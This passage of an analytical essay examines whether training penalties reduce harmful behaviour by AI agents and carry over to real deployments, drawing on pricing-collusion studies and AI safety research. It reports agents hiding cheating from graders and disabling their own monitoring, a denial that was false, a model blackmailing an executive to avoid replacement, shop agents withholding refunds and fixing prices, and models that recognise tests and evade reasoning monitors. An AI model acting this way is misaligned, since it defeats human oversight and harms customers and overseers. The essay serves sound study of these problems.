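A penalty for shortcuts would have been hard to define, because OpenAI often wants its models to find them. The models mostly cheated by looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history, which is sensible in ordinary programming.

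The agents also sometimes tried to avoid disqualification by erasing or altering their outputs and message logs to hide the cheating from the grader. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors receive, and there was little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. OpenAI learned of these attempts because the models described them in their reasoning. It would have lost much of this evidence if an earlier penalty had taught the models not to mention them.

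This account is a reconstruction by OpenAI, the company responsible, although METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, assessed the models' behaviour for it. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has still not disclosed everything. The rising rates of cheating are based on searches of old records, in which models looked for behaviour OpenAI already knew to look for. The rates show that cheating grew alongside the rewards for it, but OpenAI would have to repeat the training without those rewards to show that they caused it.

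*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) covers two cases that OpenAI described in October, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done this. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Any penalty that relies on a monitor stops working if the agent switches the monitor off, and these agents may have done so without intending to escape a penalty.

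### What developers tried besides penalties

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. It also built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the attack rate could fall more than a hundredfold without further training. The comparison changes the instructions and software at the same time, so it is unclear which matters more. OpenAI says the automatic reviewer in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, but it was not running during the evaluation.

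Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, introduce a method called GRAFT. When a monitor detects a hack, GRAFT lets the model learn from it but confines that learning to an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters that they delete after training. Deleting the adapter can also remove hacks that the monitor never detected, probably because they come from the same habits as the detected ones. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors. GRAFT also needs a monitor that recognizes some of the hacks, so it offers little protection against a harmful chain of steps in which no step looks wrong.

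Other developers have rewarded good conduct broadly, which amounts to a moral reward on a larger scale than in the repeated games. OpenAI reported that training on realistic situations, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, improved results on a wide range of alignment tests. It did not publish its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL* and trained GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, for 100 steps of 512 attempts each. The model improved in subject areas the training had not covered and on separate alignment tests. It also became harder to corrupt by telling it to play a harmful character.

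The effect was much weaker on two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect their data were not good enough for those models, or that the models had less room to improve. Either would be a problem for developers hoping to use the method on the most capable systems.

Anthropic has tried teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although in training they gave advice rather than facing such choices themselves. Documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AI systems that behave well also helped. Training directly on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

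A per-step penalty corrects particular actions in particular situations, so it is closer to training on cases that resemble the test than to teaching reasons. But teaching reasons is not a dependable replacement. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

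## How simulated incentives differ from real ones

A per-step penalty normally exists only during training. After release, the agent no longer loses points for bad decisions and acts on the habits it learned from the penalty. Its actions may now earn real money, hurt real people and break real laws, but these consequences don't affect its reward unless someone trains it again.

Those habits may not be the ones the designer intended. Suppose a penalty on the eighth skim has taught the tank agent to stop at seven. It may have learned to count to seven or to stop when the gauge reaches a certain mark. Both habits earn the same reward in training. If the owner moves the agent to a smaller tank that can spare only five units, an agent that counts will wreck the pump, while one that reads the gauge may stop in time.

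Four gaps between training and deployment decide how much of a penalty's effect survives.

| Gap | In training | After release |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm | Whatever the designer's rule or judge penalizes | Whatever customers, rivals and courts object to, perhaps years later |
| How surely someone detects it | Often every time, as with the Craftax program that reads the game's memory | Only if somebody notices the damage and can trace it |
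| How long the episode lasts | A fixed number of steps | Months or years, with no set end |
| Whether the agent takes the situation to be real | It may recognise a test | It may believe the situation is real, or suspect another test |

Pricing software is a good case for studying the first three, because researchers have both simulations and data from a real market. A shop can legally charge almost any price. But if rival shops all keep their prices high because each expects the others to do so, buyers lose money, and nobody can identify the cause by looking at a single price.

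### Pricing algorithms in simulation

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing firms, each using a simple reinforcement learning program to set its prices. The programs used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of the estimated return for every price in every situation. Each program chose from 15 prices and based each choice only on the two firms' most recent prices. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate.

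In this market the competitive price is about 1.47, at which each firm earns 0.223 per period. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.337 from each. If one firm charges the monopoly price, the other can earn about 0.412 by undercutting it. Suppose the first firm then answers by charging the competitive price for ever. Undercutting gains 0.075 once and loses 0.114 in every later period, so it is unprofitable if

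0.114 × γ/(1 − γ) > 0.075

which means a discount factor above about 0.4.

With the discount factor γ at 0.95, the programs' profits were about 85 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With γ at 0.35, they reached only 16 percent, and up to 12 points of that could be due to the coarse set of prices the programs chose from. A short horizon therefore removed most of the overcharging without any penalty. Below 0.35 the profits rose slightly again, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to γ's side effect on how fast the programs learn.

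To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to undercut its rival for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money overall in more than 95 percent of cases. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is what economists mean by collusion.

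Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the high prices and the reaction to a price cut in 1,024 pairs of programs, but dispute the original study's explanation. When they forced one program to raise its price, the other responded with the same price cut in 960 pairs. In nine pairs out of ten, both programs returned to the same prices from every possible starting point. A single undercut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, as in the original study. But the best plan against the partner's fixed strategy, which could include repeated undercutting, raised profits by 17.5 percent on average. The programs had never tried such plans for long enough to learn that they were profitable.

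On the other side, Calvano and colleagues found that after a small forced price cut, both programs cut further before recovering, which they find hard to explain as a mechanical return to stable prices. In about half of their sessions, neither program could gain by changing its own strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained most of their pairs for a fixed time, but in the five pairs they trained to the original stopping rule, a program could still gain an average of 10.4 percent by changing its strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's calculation covers every possible plan against the partner, so it is better evidence on whether undercutting could be profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) also proves that Q-learning can sustain high prices without any punishment.

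The most useful part of the audit for judging penalties is a test in which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped all learning and paired programs from separate training runs. The average fell from 0.669 to 0.134 on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The programs had learned habits that produced high prices with one particular partner, rather than learning to overcharge in general. A test in the original pairs could not have revealed this.

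A pricing program's good habits could be as specific to its training partner as its bad ones, so a penalty that stops overcharging in one simulated pair may do nothing in another. Regulators also can't rely on bad habits failing to transfer. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) found that programs allowed to react only to their own past price could learn simpler habits, some of which kept prices high with new partners.

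### German petrol stations

At a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle. For a shop that changed its prices every ten minutes, this many periods would take about 16 years, although prices begin to rise much earlier. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) add in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. Evidence from a real market is therefore especially valuable.

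In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where learning-based pricing software became widely available in 2017. They could not observe which stations bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in four habits, such as how often a station changed its price and how fast it reacted to rivals. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that they counted a station as an adopter if at least two habits changed within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

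Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of its brand had adopted. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors, which suggests that the software weakened competition and did not just improve demand forecasts. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40 percent. In an earlier version, Assad and colleagues estimated a 28 percent rise in areas with two stations when both adopted, and no change when only one did.

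These figures show that buyers probably paid more, but they establish the cause less firmly than a simulation could. The researchers inferred which stations had adopted pricing software and never saw the software itself. If neighbouring stations bought the same product, the vendor might have coordinated their prices through shared data, without any program learning to do so. Once every station in an area had adopted the software, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a rise. The simulated programs reacted to cuts and rises alike, so something different may have happened in Germany. Matching cuts could be a form of punishment or ordinary competition for customers.

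Competition law would not provide the missing penalty either. Clark and Ershov note that in most countries it focuses on communication between firms, so a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not break it. An agent trained to avoid illegal acts could therefore overcharge buyers for years without doing anything its training had discouraged.

### Language models that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 run both firms in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, and told it to maximize long-run profit. The models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, without needing hundreds of thousands of periods. Small changes in wording affected the prices, which were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases the number of units sold. When the researchers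 inserted worries about a price war into a model's notes and reran the market from that point, its prices rose. Fish and colleagues later found high prices with GPT-5.2 as well.

The tendency to collude also varies between models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets of four firms using the cheapest models from four companies. Markets with only Claude models captured 79 percent of the extra profit available to a monopolist, Gemini markets 72 percent and DeepSeek markets 24 percent. GPT markets captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive than the single-model markets of the models they combined, though Gemini earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek models that followed its lead on price. A judge who penalized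 whichever firm raised its price first would therefore miss the firms that profited most.

Other differences between firms can make collusion harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that unequal patience undermines it, because an agent that gives little weight to later profits has more reason to undercut its competitors. A simulation that gives every firm the same model and the same horizon may overstate the danger in a real market, or understate it if the simulation leaves out a competitor that leads prices upward.

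*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested a penalty directly. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 periods under the instructions that had produced the higher prices in Fish and colleagues' study. One treatment added a warning that someone was monitoring the market. Another reduced each firm's profit by a detection probability multiplied by the firm's accumulated overcharge.

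| Treatment | Average price | Index (0 competitive, 1 monopoly) | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 |
| Deduction from profit | 1.508 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 |

The deduction grows with past overcharging, so it suits harm that accumulates. Garra took the idea from the economist Joseph Harrington. In Harrington's model of cartels, damages that scale with the overcharge lower the eventual price, but a fixed fine leaves it unchanged. The models adapted to the lower profits without being told the formula, and their notes contained no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator.

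Seven runs per treatment is a small sample, but a larger obstacle to applying the result to real markets is that the program computed the competitive price from the demand formula, which no real regulator has. Garra also measured prices in the last 50 periods, while the deductions were still running, so the result shows that models respond to a penalty while it is in force, but not what they would charge after it ended. Lee describes a related experiment, *Institutional AI* (2026), in which outside enforcement reduced collusion between language models and a written prohibition did not.

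### Simulated and real shops

A shop involves customers and suppliers as well as prices, so an agent running one has more ways to behave badly. Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs introduced in 2025, gives a language model a simulated vending machine, some starting money and a daily fee. The model orders stock by email and sets prices, and its score depends on how much money it makes. Early models often failed because of mistakes such as forgetting an order or misreading a delivery date.

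Later models became more capable and less scrupulous. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximize its balance, promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. It also misled suppliers to get better terms and, in a version with competing machines, persuaded rivals to agree on prices. The instruction partly encouraged this conduct, and the scoring rewarded it, since an unpaid refund stays in the account and a simulated customer never sues.

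*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* cites Anthropic's Project Vend as a small real case of a model with authority over prices. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with help from Andon Labs. Rather than overcharging, it gave discounts to employees who argued for them and sold metal cubes at a loss. It also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. In a second phase, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures mostly made a profit, but they were still naive about the law. The shop was ready to agree a fixed price for a future delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

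The comparison can't show that real customers made Claude kinder, because the models, instructions and customers all differed. Anthropic's employees negotiated, joked and tried to trick the shop, while simulated customers mostly bought things. The real shop does show how much a list of penalties can leave out. A designer who had watched the simulation would have penalized false refunds and price-fixing, but would probably not have thought to penalize an onion futures contract.

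### When a model suspects a test

A language model may also behave differently because it thinks no real person is affected. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put models into an invented company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the cases where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so whatever made a case look real may also have made blackmail more likely.

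Newer models appear better at spotting tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports more signs than before that the model detected it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make a good test score harder to interpret, though they don't establish how the model would behave in ordinary use.

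Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1 percent of the episodes it recognises as tests and in 20 percent of those it believes are real. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, the measured rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

If a new version recognises 99 percent, the measured rate falls to about 1.2 percent, although its conduct in real situations is no better.

Training with a penalty has the same problem. In 1,000 training episodes, the new version would commit about ten violations in episodes it recognised as tests and two in episodes it took to be real. Most of the penalties would therefore correct its behaviour in tests, where violations were already rare. A model that can tell tests from real situations could learn restraint only in tests, much as the honesty of the late version of o3 depended on what it thought the grader wanted.

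Simulations can also exaggerate harm, because a model that treats a simulated shop as a game may cheat there but deal honestly with real customers. And agents can do real damage in what their developer regards as a test, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The effect of a penalty validated only in simulation is therefore unknown after release, and running more simulated episodes of the same kind will not reveal it.

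### What a convincing test of transfer would measure

The comparison must include two agents that differ only in whether they were trained with the penalty. Suppose the penalty reduces harmful episodes from 20 per thousand to 2 in simulation, and from 20 to 11 in real shops. Half of the reduction, 9 out of 18, has carried over. Testing only the penalized agent would show 11 harmful episodes per thousand, but not whether the penalty had helped.

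The test should freeze both agents, as in the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, and expose them to partners, customers and suppliers that neither met in training. It should switch off the penalty to show which habits remain without it. It should also run well past the length of a training episode, to catch agents that behave well only for that long.

Auditors should measure harm using metrics that were not part of the training reward. For a shop, these could be its margins compared with those of similar shops, the share of promised refunds that customers receive, and complaints upheld by an independent person. Auditors should also examine a random sample of episodes in which the monitor found nothing.

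Researchers could separate the effect of a real setting from the effect of the agent believing it is real by copying real episodes into a simulator and varying the details that reveal the test. If the agent behaves worse as the copy becomes more convincing, its ordinary test results are too favourable. Asking the agent whether it is being tested is a weaker check, because it can detect signs of a test without reporting them.

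Real trials raise an ethical problem, because someone has to deploy an agent without the penalty. Low stakes, prompt compensation and a block on the worst actions would limit the damage. For a fair comparison, both agents would need the same safeguards, and the researchers would have to count blocked attempts. A developer could also introduce the penalized agent in randomly chosen shops first. That would improve on the German petrol study, where nobody outside the companies knew which stations had adopted the software or when. For pricing agents, the developer would have to randomize whole local markets, since petrol margins rose only where every station had adopted the software.

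The rarer a harm is, the more episodes a trial needs to detect it. If 300 independent episodes pass without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 incident-free episodes, and if the harm takes a year to appear, each episode has to last a year.
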